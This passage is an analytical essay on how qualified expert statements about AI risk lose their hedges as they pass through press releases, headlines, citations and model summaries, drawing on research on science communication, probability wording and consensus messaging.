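A language model's summary could lose a hedge such as "in my view" and still do well on the measures that lead some researchers to think models have largely solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) traces this view to three findings: people tend to prefer models' summaries to human ones, models acting as judges rate those summaries higher, and the summaries contain fewer invented details. Readers may prefer a sentence without the hedge because it is smoother, and leaving the hedge out does not add an invented detail.

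None of these tests measures how models summarise experts' statements about AI risk. The closest evidence, from *From 'May' to 'Is'*, suggests that 2026 models still tend to add certainty, but its examples come from medicine and science. A direct test would need few new tools. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries that covers missing hedges and whether claims stay attributed to the people who made them instead of "generalizing to broader consensus".

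Researchers could apply such a checklist to summaries of Hubinger's post, which uses "I", not "we", when giving the 10 per cent figure. The summary "Anthropic researchers put the risk above 10 per cent" appears to be sourced word for word, but it would fail because it attributes one person's estimate to a group.

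## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A hedged statement can change in the expert's own wording, a press release, a news story, a headline or a later citation. For each of thirteen statements, the table gives the change that most altered its meaning and the step where that change first appeared. Most of the statements changed in several ways, so picking one change for each is a judgement. The table omits the language models' 10 per cent figure because nobody can trace it to the texts it came from.

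| Statement | Question affected | Main change | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey, 2022 | How likely? | "Plausible" that AI "could" became AI "will" | Press release |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | How many of whom? | About half of 162 respondents became half of AI researchers | Later citation |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | How likely? | A priority "alongside" nuclear war became a risk "on scale with" it | Press release |
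| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | On what condition? | The means to slow AI if needed became a call to slow it | Headline |
| Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent | By when? | Quoted answers with no date acquired a limit of thirty years | Interview or news story |
| Amodei's 25 per cent | What outcome? | "Really, really badly" became the destruction of humanity | Speaker, who left it undefined |
| Clifford's two years | What outcome? | "Many humans – not all humans" became everyone | News story |
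| Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" | Who said it? | One person became researchers at Anthropic | Summary above a news story |
| Delphi study, 2026 | How likely? | At least 10 per cent for each of 18 risks became a single 10 per cent | News story |
| AI 2027 | How likely? | One of two endings became a prediction | Headline |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion, 2026 | How likely? | An uncertain possibility became something AI "will" cause | News story |
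| Etzioni's poll, 2016 | What outcome? | A late date for superintelligence became the absence of a threat | The pollster's own article |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | What outcome? | Doubt about one method became doubt about AGI | Headline |

Nine of the thirteen main changes concern likelihood or outcome. Only one concerns a date and one a condition, partly because many of the original statements contained neither. For seven statements, later versions also referred to a larger group, replacing a specialism, a sample or a single adviser with "experts" or "researchers". Readers can easily miss this change because the new sentence may still contain the original "could" and percentage.

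### How a guess comes to look like a fact

The philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing scientists at the Salk Institute in California, and wrote up the results with the sociologist Steve Woolgar. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, sort scientific statements into five types, according to the qualifying phrases around them, which they call "modalities". Applied to AI, the types might look like this (the examples are invented):

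| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | "Perhaps advanced AI could escape human control" |
| 2 | Claim that draws attention to its evidence | "There is some evidence that advanced AI could escape human control" |
| 3 | Claim with a source | "Smith reported that advanced AI could escape human control" |
| 4 | Plain assertion, as in a textbook | "Advanced AI could escape human control" |
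| 5 | Assumption that nobody needs to state | "Which company will lose control first?" |

Deleting "Smith reported that" turns a type 3 statement into a type 4 statement. Latour and Woolgar describe laboratory work as a struggle to persuade colleagues to drop such modalities and cite a result as established. Rivals try to add modalities, for example by writing in a review that a conclusion is premature.

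A laboratory result may deserve to move up the scale if rivals have tried to refute it and failed, but a forecast of AI catastrophe can move up without passing any test. The radio bulletin that began "There is a more than 10% chance" presented Hubinger's guess as a type 4 statement within about a day of his post, though nobody had learned anything new about the risk in the meantime.

Repetition also made the scientists more confident. They might dismiss a single peak on a chart as noise, but if the same peak appeared again under conditions they considered independent, they would often conclude that a substance was there. A reader who sees similar estimates from Hinton, Amodei and Musk in one list may reason the same way. The reader's inference is weaker than the scientists' because the three men have heard one another's views.

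Latour and Woolgar warn that wording is an unreliable guide to how factual a statement seems. Naming a source can weaken a claim by reminding readers that somebody made it, or strengthen it by showing that it has support. The phrase "according to a survey of AI researchers" could do either, so deleting it doesn't always make the sentence more convincing.

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, studied what happens to such statements in popular reporting by comparing research reports in the journal Science with short accounts of the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. A biologist had written that carrion-eating bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion, and that his observations suggested they passed food to nest mates. The magazine stated both as fact. Another team had listed four other mammals with as little genetic variation as the cheetah. The magazine's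 writer left them out and compared cheetahs with specially bred laboratory mice, which made the cheetahs seem more remarkable.

Her most serious example began with two psychologists who had tested mathematically gifted children. They wrote that they "favor the hypothesis that" sex differences in mathematical achievement result from superior male ability, and that their data fitted "numerous alternative hypotheses". Newsweek quoted them accurately but started the quotation after "We favor the hypothesis that". It also reported that more than half the boys in one group, and none of the girls, had scored above 600. The psychologists had left that group out when they described their most extreme results because it contained only 22 children.

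Fahnestock gives two explanations. First, researchers write to convince other specialists that an observation is valid, so they hedge against objections those specialists could raise. Popular writers want to show that the observation matters, and few of their readers could raise those objections. Second, she draws on classical rhetoric, in which people arguing in public move from whether something is true to what caused it, whether it is good or bad, and what to do about it. A general audience has little patience with the first question, so writers tend to treat it as settled.

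The second explanation fits the AI cases better because her popular accounts mostly celebrate science, while most of these stories are warnings. "Should we slow AI down?" makes a livelier headline than "Should we develop tools that would let us slow it down?", and several editors reported "Pacing the Frontier" as if it answered the first question.

She calls the study preliminary, and because she selected her examples, it can't show how often popular accounts add certainty. She also points out that specialists may not take a hedge literally. James Watson and Francis Crick ended their first paper on DNA by remarking that a possible copying mechanism had "not escaped our notice", and their colleagues understood at once that this was an enormous claim. A journalist who made the remark bolder would have helped general readers understand it more as the specialists did.

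### Exaggeration before the reporter arrives

For Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, the main question was where exaggeration enters. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article in one of three ways:

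| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it (per cent) | News stories that did, if the release did (per cent) | News stories that did, if the release did not (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| A correlation presented more strongly as a cause | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36 | 86 | 10 |

The number of stories in each group gives a rough idea of how much exaggeration was already in the releases. For advice, 172 stories followed an exaggerated release and 188 followed one that was not exaggerated:

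- 0.58 × 172 ≈ 100 exaggerated stories
- 0.17 × 188 ≈ 32 exaggerated stories

About three-quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice (100 of 132) followed a press release that also exaggerated the advice. In the rest, the exaggeration first appeared in the news story.

The pattern doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstates a result to a press officer may also overstate it to a reporter. The comparison also uses the journal article as its baseline, and the article may itself be exaggerated. But the link seems stable. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a follow-up using releases from 2014 and 2015, again found a strong association between overstatement in releases and in news.

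Scientists usually see what press officers write, so press officers are not solely to blame. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) notes that scientists approve university releases. Fahnestock found something similar in interviews. Researchers who had studied hibernating bears told the magazine that the work might one day help people with kidney disease, the kind of hope that scientists rarely include in reports to their peers.

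The three-quarters share can't be applied to AI risk. Two of the thirteen statements first changed in a press release, and neither release came from a university. One apparently came from a company that sells internet security, and the other from the campaign group that had organised the statement. Hinton, Clifford and Hubinger spoke or posted in public, so reporters could work from their words without a release.

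### Authority from citations alone

Later writers can strengthen a published claim just by citing it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed one medical belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis.

Of the ten papers with original data on the question, four supported the belief, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to original data, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six. Later authors mostly ignored the contrary data, though nobody had refuted them. Even members of the laboratory that produced the supporting papers had some contrary data of their own that they never cited.

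Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to an earlier one. If ten reviews cite a study and ten later papers cite each review, 100 two-step paths lead to a single study. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to more than 220,000. One review article lay on 63 per cent of all paths.

Some claims also became firmer as they were cited. One paper suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come first. In the closest parallel to the AI cases, another paper stated that the belief had been "widely accepted" and cited two sources, one of which had said that the deposits might have nothing to do with the death of muscle fibres.

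None of this shows that the belief is false, since people can cite a true claim carelessly too. Greenberg studied only one belief, but other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among surgeons who believed in an operation, while an article that questioned its value received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two often-repeated statistics, one through a network of 764 documents and the other through 2,926.

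Nobody seems to have built such a network for claims about AI risk. The 2022 AI Impacts survey would be a good place to start, because some people who repeated its best-known result took it from one another. The survey also found that 25 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, a result that is neglected.

Researchers who check quotations one at a time find many mistakes, even in peer-reviewed journals. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims attributed to a source. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way, and that in 8.0 per cent the source did not support the claim at all. One minor error they give as an example is "42 patients" where the source had reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The website of *If Anyone Builds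 It, Everyone Dies* made the same kind of mistake about the number of people behind its 48 per cent figure.

An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent. The apparent fall of a third since then is mostly due to a change in method. When the researchers applied the newer method to the older studies, they got 17.0 per cent, almost the same as today, and they found no improvement since the 1980s.

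Errors also build up along a chain of citations. Suppose that a claim passes through five writers, each with an 8 per cent chance of seriously misrepresenting the version before:

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34 per cent

The claim then has about a one in three chance of being seriously misreported at some point. This estimate assumes that the writers err independently and at the medical rate. But individual studies found very different rates, and journalists and campaigners may do better or worse than doctors.

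A citation may reassure readers who never follow it. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". A web link, such as the one in Tegmark's Time article, can also reassure readers who never open it.

### When news adds doubt

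Pei and Jurgens found that news reports sound less certain than research abstracts, which is the best evidence that journalists don't simply remove doubt. They matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with the sentences that reported them in American news, and used a language model trained on human ratings to score how certain each sounded. The difference remained after they controlled for field, journal, sentence length and other factors. Journalists more often expressed uncertainty about numbers, perhaps because they round them and write "roughly". They also tended to sound less certain about findings that included a firm recommendation.

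Pei and Jurgens's method may have missed the worst distortions. They paired sentences only if they shared at least three significant words and enough of their vocabulary overall, which would exclude a finding that a reporter had completely rewritten. They found the news sentences by looking for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", which many headlines lack. They also compared the news only with abstracts, which may sound more certain than the papers they summarise.

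Even so, their result is compatible with that of Sumner and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A sentence can sound tentative and still claim too much. A measure of certainty might score "AI could wipe out humanity, say half of researchers" as cautious because it contains "could", even though "half of researchers" is unsupported. Sumner and colleagues also found that most news stories about health did not exaggerate in the ways they measured.

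### Why careful people drop qualifications

Most of these changes can happen without anyone being dishonest. Sumner and colleagues note that journalists have to produce more copy in less time, which makes them more dependent on press releases. A headline writer has room for about ten words, so a description like "authors at two machine-learning conferences who replied to an email" would leave no space for the finding.

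The British data give little support to the idea, which press officers and campaigners may hold, that a stronger claim gets more attention. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 52 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to about 20 percentage points. The data also cannot show whether the same release would have done better with bolder wording.

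A campaigner who believes that AI may kill everyone also has a moral reason to be brief, because a warning only helps if people read it. Someone who believes that such fears distract people from the good AI could do has a similar reason to shorten "more than 25 years away" to "not a threat". Both may think the omitted detail is trivial beside the main point, so neither is necessarily lying.

A warning can make a company's products sound powerful and its managers responsible, while reassurance helps it sell those products and keep regulators away. Since the company may benefit from either message, its interests alone don't show whether a statement is exaggerated.

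Experts hedge most when addressing their peers, because a reviewer may rebut an unqualified claim in a paper, while the same claim on television may get them invited back. An expert may also leave out contrary evidence without noticing. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the speaker recalls citing three twin studies on children's language problems in talks but forgetting a fourth, with very different results, for a year or two. The speaker knew those results well and had collaborated with the researchers who found them, but had already formed a clear view and had more trouble remembering findings that contradicted it.

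A reporter can also mislead readers while quoting everyone perfectly, by choosing the most quotable person. Suppose that one expert in twenty puts the risk of catastrophe above 50 per cent. A reporter who calls twenty experts at random has this chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If a story reports only the most alarming of twenty expert opinions, readers get an extreme view even if the story keeps every hedge. The same is true at the other end of the scale, where "zero" is more quotable than "probably below 1 per cent, but I'm not sure".

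Research on climate change suggests that the media don't choose speakers by their standing among scientists. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* compares 224 prominent contrarians with 224 climate scientists, and finds that the scientists had about 17 times as much authority, measured by citations from other researchers. On AI risk, however, eminent researchers disagree with one another. Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award, so a reporter could not use eminence to choose between them.

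### False, unsupported, incomplete and fair

Some of the later claims were false. Nobody AAAI surveyed had called AGI an "unrealistic goal", Hubinger was not a former employee, and the AI 2027 team had not predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027. Anyone with the original could have corrected these errors quickly.

Other claims were unsupported, which is harder to correct. The AI Impacts survey can neither establish nor rule out that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Marks's remark about what "AI developers" believe is equally hard to check. A fact-checker who labels such a claim "false" makes a new claim about the profession with no better evidence.

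A third group of claims were true but incomplete, such as those listing Amodei's 25 per cent among extinction estimates or quoting AAAI's 76 per cent without the survey's date. Whether such an omission matters depends on how the reader uses the claim. The missing date hardly affects a history of opinion about AI, but it could mislead an investor.

Some short versions were fair, such as SiliconANGLE's headline about "Pacing the Frontier" and Exame's opening sentence about the Delphi study. A paraphrase can omit some hedges as long as it matches the original on whichever of the six questions the reader is likely to care about.

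The cases also differ in who was responsible for the error. In at least six of the thirteen, the source made the error or made it likely. Etzioni drew the wrong conclusion from his own poll, and the Center for AI Safety wrote a headline that overstated its own statement. Amodei did not define the outcome he was talking about. Michael and colleagues shortened their survey items for their charts, the AI 2027 team put their most likely year in the title, and the 2026 paper's abstract was firmer than its text. Clifford and Hubinger plainly stated the crucial limits, "not all humans" and "I personally think", but some writers left them out.

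### What thirteen chosen cases cannot show

These cases were suitable because the original wording is known and later versions clearly depend on it. This requirement favours famous speakers, large surveys and striking numbers. It leaves out private briefings, most broadcasts, and remarks that changed too much for anyone to trace them to their source.

The choice of cases also favours errors, so the table can't show how common they are. Suppose journalists wrote 1,000 stories about one survey and somebody collected 20 distorted ones. The collection would look the same whether 30 of the stories were distorted or 900. For the same reason, the table can't settle whether people exaggerate the danger more often than they play it down. Most of the main changes it lists made the danger sound greater, but a different choice of cases could have reversed that.

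To measure how common distortion is, researchers would have to start from the statements instead of the errors, as Sumner and colleagues did when they took every relevant release from 20 universities in one year. For AI risk, they could gather all the stories about a survey, draw a random sample and apply the six-question check to each. If about 30 per cent were distorted, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about this many stories:

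1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each journal article with its release and news stories. At that rate, coding 323 stories would take roughly 1,100 hours, or less if the coders had to read the survey only once. They would need a larger sample if many stories were copied from the same agency report, because one reporter's mistake would count many times.

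## Practices that keep the qualifications

Experts can do the most to keep a claim's qualifications, because everyone else works from their words. Press offices, survey teams, reporters and campaigners can each preserve those qualifications later. Researchers have tested some of these practices in large experiments, mostly on climate change, unemployment and health. The only evidence for the others is that people who neglected them made mistakes.

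### Giving the number and its limits together

An expert can state the outcome, the period and the condition in the same sentence as the probability. Amodei might have said (the wording is invented), "I think there's a 25 per cent chance that AI kills most people or creates a lasting dictatorship by 2050, if companies carry on as they are." Anyone who quotes that sentence in full includes these details, and an editor correcting a headline can find the right wording in it. Reporters can still leave out part of the sentence, as some did with Hubinger's "I personally think".

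A vague description of an outcome may also change how readers understand its probability. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The sentences differ in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause. The researchers advise defining events as precisely as possible and giving probabilities mainly for unambiguous ones.

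### What readers think "very unlikely" means

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, uses calibrated language, in which each probability word has a fixed numerical range. Budescu and colleagues tested four of the words on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, who read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

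| Phrase | IPCC meaning (per cent) | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | Over 90 | 86 | 90 |
| Likely | Over 66 | 67 | 70 |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | Under 33 | 33 | 24 |
| Very unlikely | Under 10 | 33 | 17 |
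| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Without numbers, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely", and more than three times the IPCC's upper limit of 10 per cent for "very unlikely". Letting readers open the table made little difference. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent. Half the readers still took "very unlikely" to mean about 17 per cent or more, although the sentence defined it as less than 10 per cent.

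The test sentences may have caused some of this. The researchers rewrote several of them to get enough low-probability examples, and three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained "not". One said it was very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the two negatives would have given a high number.

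A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), tested 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the IPCC's probability words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

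*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) suggested redefining probability words to match how people use them. Among British and Australian readers, this raised the share of readings that fitted the definitions from 26 to about 40 per cent. Most readings still didn't fit, which is a good reason to follow the paper's other recommendation and always print a numerical range beside the word. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* takes a similar view, noting that the research consistently criticises probability words used alone.

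Institutions define probability words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent for the IPCC, 66 to 90 for EFSA and 60 to 90 for NATO. An event with a 95 per cent chance is therefore "likely" for the IPCC but not for EFSA or NATO.

The AI Impacts median of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. A headline could accurately use that phrase or say "1 in 20", but a reader who sees "very unlikely" might imagine a risk of 33 per cent, so a phrase chosen to reassure people could exaggerate the danger. "Very unlikely" also covers both 9 per cent and 1 in 10,000, and that difference matters greatly when the outcome is extinction. A scale for AI risk would need more categories for low probabilities.

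Word choice can change how much agreement readers see. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely" than with a positive one such as "a small probability". A journalist who writes that experts consider an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore make them seem more divided, even without mentioning how much they agree.

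A fixed scale helps only if authors apply it consistently. The IPCC has not updated its framework since 2010, when Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set it out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the report that followed, and that the differences between the framework's three sets of terms remain unclear. Calibrated language also can't improve a guess. An institution whose experts can't agree on a probability may do better to record the disagreement, as the International AI Safety Report does, than to choose a word that hides it.

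### What admitting uncertainty costs in trust

Experts may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single number and others saw the number with a range. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

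| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but had no statistically clear effect on trust. The verbal warning reduced both kinds of trust. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55.

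The verbal warning also contained less information than the numerical one, so this doesn't mean that numbers are always better than words. The range "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" shows readers how wrong the figure of 1,484,000 unemployed people might be, which "somewhat higher or lower" does not.

In the fifth experiment, readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9 per cent made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on how certain the figure seemed, in this experiment or an earlier one. Writing "an estimated 10 per cent" about AI risk may therefore convey no more uncertainty than writing "10 per cent".

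Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which tested COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source.

All these figures described things that somebody could in principle count. A range for the probability of human extinction from AI describes the future and comes from judgement, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. Readers may also ignore how wide a range is. In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An expert whose range is 1 to 40 per cent should therefore say in words that it is very wide and explain why.

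### Press releases

Press officers often worry that a cautious release will get no coverage. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases about health research. For some releases, they suggested claims that matched the evidence. If researchers had only observed that wine drinkers had more cancer, the suggested claim would be that wine "may" increase the risk, but an experiment could support "increases". For others, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a fourth received only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

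The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories in two ways. They compared the groups as they had randomly assigned them, and they also compared releases according to the wording that finally appeared:

| Result (per cent) | With and without a suggestion | With and without the wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56 and 52 | 60 and 32 |
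| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62 and 60 | 67 and 39 |
| News stories with a statement about cause and effect | 15 and 10 | 20 and under 1 |
| Releases that led to news, by matching claims | 55 and 55 | Within 2 points of each other |
| Releases that led to news, by statement about cause | 53 and 56 | 66 and 52 |

The differences in the middle column are small, and among the measures of accuracy only the headline difference is statistically significant. One reason the differences are small is that many press offices were already writing carefully. About 70 per cent of release headlines matched the evidence without a suggestion, compared with 76 per cent with one. Even if every news headline had copied its release, the groups could have differed by only about 6 percentage points.

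The right-hand column shows larger differences, but press officers and scientists chose which releases had the careful wording. Scientists who insist on careful wording may also be more careful with reporters, so the wording may not explain all of the differences.

For statements about cause and effect, a rough calculation brings the two comparisons together. These statements appeared in 40 per cent of releases in the groups that received the suggestion and in 17 per cent in the others. If the suggestion affected the news only through the release, the share of stories that repeated a statement because the release contained it was:

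(15 − 10) ÷ (40 − 17) ≈ 22 per cent

This is close to the 20 per cent in the right-hand column, although the randomised difference is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. A press officer who adds a caveat might therefore expect about one story in five to keep it. That rate is low, but almost no stories included a caveat when the release didn't.

The trial found no sign that careful claims reduced coverage. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect got more coverage, but the randomised comparison doesn't confirm this, so it would be wrong to tell press officers that caveats attract journalists.

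Press offices can also change without a researcher editing their drafts. In the two years before the trial, fewer than 10 per cent of releases about observational studies included an explicit caveat about cause. During the trial, over 30 per cent of the drafts included one before anyone suggested it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstatement fell after research drew attention to it. Press officers had welcomed that research, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that it caused the change.

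Adams and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to other kinds of caution but say this has yet to be confirmed. Releases about AI risk also often come from companies and campaign groups, which may have more to gain from bold wording than a university does. But a careful headline needn't be longer. The Center for AI Safety used 14 words to say the risk of extinction was "on Scale with Nuclear War". "AI scientists: make reducing extinction risk a global priority" has nine words and matches the statement the scientists signed.

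### Survey results that are harder to misquote

A survey team can print the exact question, the number of people who answered it, the response rate and the spread of answers next to the headline figure. The placement matters because Budescu and colleagues found that people who could look up the IPCC's definitions understood its terms little better than those who couldn't. AI Impacts published the number of answers to each question, but not beside the "48% of respondents" in its summary, and campaigners who repeated the figure also left the number out.

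Chart labels also need to keep the qualifications, because people copy charts without the surrounding text. Michael and colleagues dropped two hedges from their label. Three more words would have kept both: "AI decisions could plausibly cause nuclear-level catastrophe this century."

If two wordings of a survey question give different results, researchers can report both in one sentence, such as "The median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording." A campaigner who wanted to quote only the higher number would then have to cut the sentence. The organisers of an open letter have good reason to keep the joint text short, but they could also ask each signatory for a probability, an outcome and a date, and publish the answers anonymously alongside the list of names.

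### Reporting and correcting a claim

Reporters and campaigners can attribute an estimate to the person who made it, as NDTV did with Hubinger's, and mention how much other experts differ. They should link to the original question or post, because another news story may already contain the same mistake.

A correction should appear on the article itself and include the right wording. Clifford, for example, could have answered the headlines about his two-year estimate by writing (again invented), "I said that models available in two years might help people make weapons that kill many, not that AI would wipe us out." Editors can also correct photo captions and the summaries above articles, where LBC and the Los Angeles Times overstated their claims.

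An invented but typical sentence about the 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much a careful writer can fit into a small space: "Half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity." A more accurate version takes 55 words:

> In a 2023 survey with a 15 per cent response rate, about half of 661 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people would some day fail to control AI, causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. On a question that named no cause, the median answer was 5 per cent.

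| Misleading version | Rewrite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| No date or response rate | "In a 2023 survey with a 15 per cent response rate" | Opinions change, and most of those invited didn't reply |
| "Half of AI researchers" | "About half of 661 AI researchers" | The result describes the people who answered this question |
| "Believe there is" | "Gave" | They were giving their best guesses |
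| "A 10 per cent chance" | "At least a 10 per cent chance" | Some gave much higher probabilities |
| "AI will wipe out humanity" | "Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" | The question included both outcomes |
| No cause | "People would some day fail to control AI" | The question named this cause and set no date |
| One result | "On a question that named no cause, the median answer was 5 per cent" | The result depends on the wording |

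The rewrite also omits the qualifier "permanent", which described the disempowerment, and the fact that the researchers had published in six particular venues. A writer with less space could cut the last sentence first, since the rest is accurate without it, but readers would then see only the higher of the two results. A nine-word headline such as "AI researchers split on risk of catastrophe, survey finds" gives no number to misquote.

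### Telling people that experts agree

Consensus messaging means telling the public what share of experts agree, usually to correct a belief that experts are divided. Climate campaigners, for example, often say that 97 per cent of scientists accept that people are causing global warming. Van der Linden, Leizerowitz and colleagues tested such messages on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. They argue that learning of the consensus raises people's estimates of how many scientists agree, which makes them more likely to accept that climate change is happening and to worry about it, and in turn to support action.

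*The Gateway Belief Model* is a large, later replication by the researchers who proposed the model. Other researchers dispute the statistical methods behind the later steps, and some could not reproduce the result. The first step is easier to accept, since people who have just read "97 per cent" will give a higher estimate of agreement. It is less clear how much this changes their opinion of climate policy.

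Consensus messages can also affect how people see scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, examined how these messages shape beliefs about climate change by changing how credible climate scientists seem. If a claimed consensus on AI turned out to be false, researchers who never claimed one might also lose credibility, though the experiment didn't test this.

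Consensus messages about AI have both promoted it and warned against it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research by making people think that scientists agreed. A company could presumably tell people in the same way that experts see no danger.

Readers respond to the agreement they are told about, and few can check whether it exists. A false claim of consensus may therefore be as persuasive as a true one. Anyone who cites consensus to persuade readers needs to measure it first.

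For AI risk, the available measurements support only modest claims. A campaigner who mentions the low response rate can cite Field's survey to show that most respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but not that "experts agree that AI threatens humanity". Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. So even a well-measured consensus among AI experts may not be a consensus among people who know the arguments about risk.

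### Whether caveats weaken a warning

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may object that these practices make the warning easy to ignore, since people raising an alarm don't usually state their uncertainty. Opponents can also exploit honest doubt. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC use uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. The experiments on wording partly support this objection, because people trusted a number less after a vague verbal warning and saw less consensus behind "unlikely".

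But those results are mainly evidence against vague or badly chosen caveats. Giving a range reduced trust much less than saying "somewhat higher or lower", and "a small probability" avoids the problem with "unlikely". Adams and colleagues cite parallel research that found caveats in science news made researchers seem less confident without making readers less interested.

Some qualifications may make a warning harder to ignore. "AI could kill us all" gives no probability or date, so a reader can dismiss it as science fiction. "I think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" is more specific and, for many people, probably more frightening. A warning also doesn't need certainty to justify action. A doctor who finds a lump with a 5 per cent chance of being cancer will usually order a test, and patients who are told those odds don't think she is wasting their time.

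Journalists exaggerated the AI 2027 scenario into a firm prediction, so later headlines could announce that the apocalypse had been postponed. Keeping the original qualifications would have given critics less to mock.

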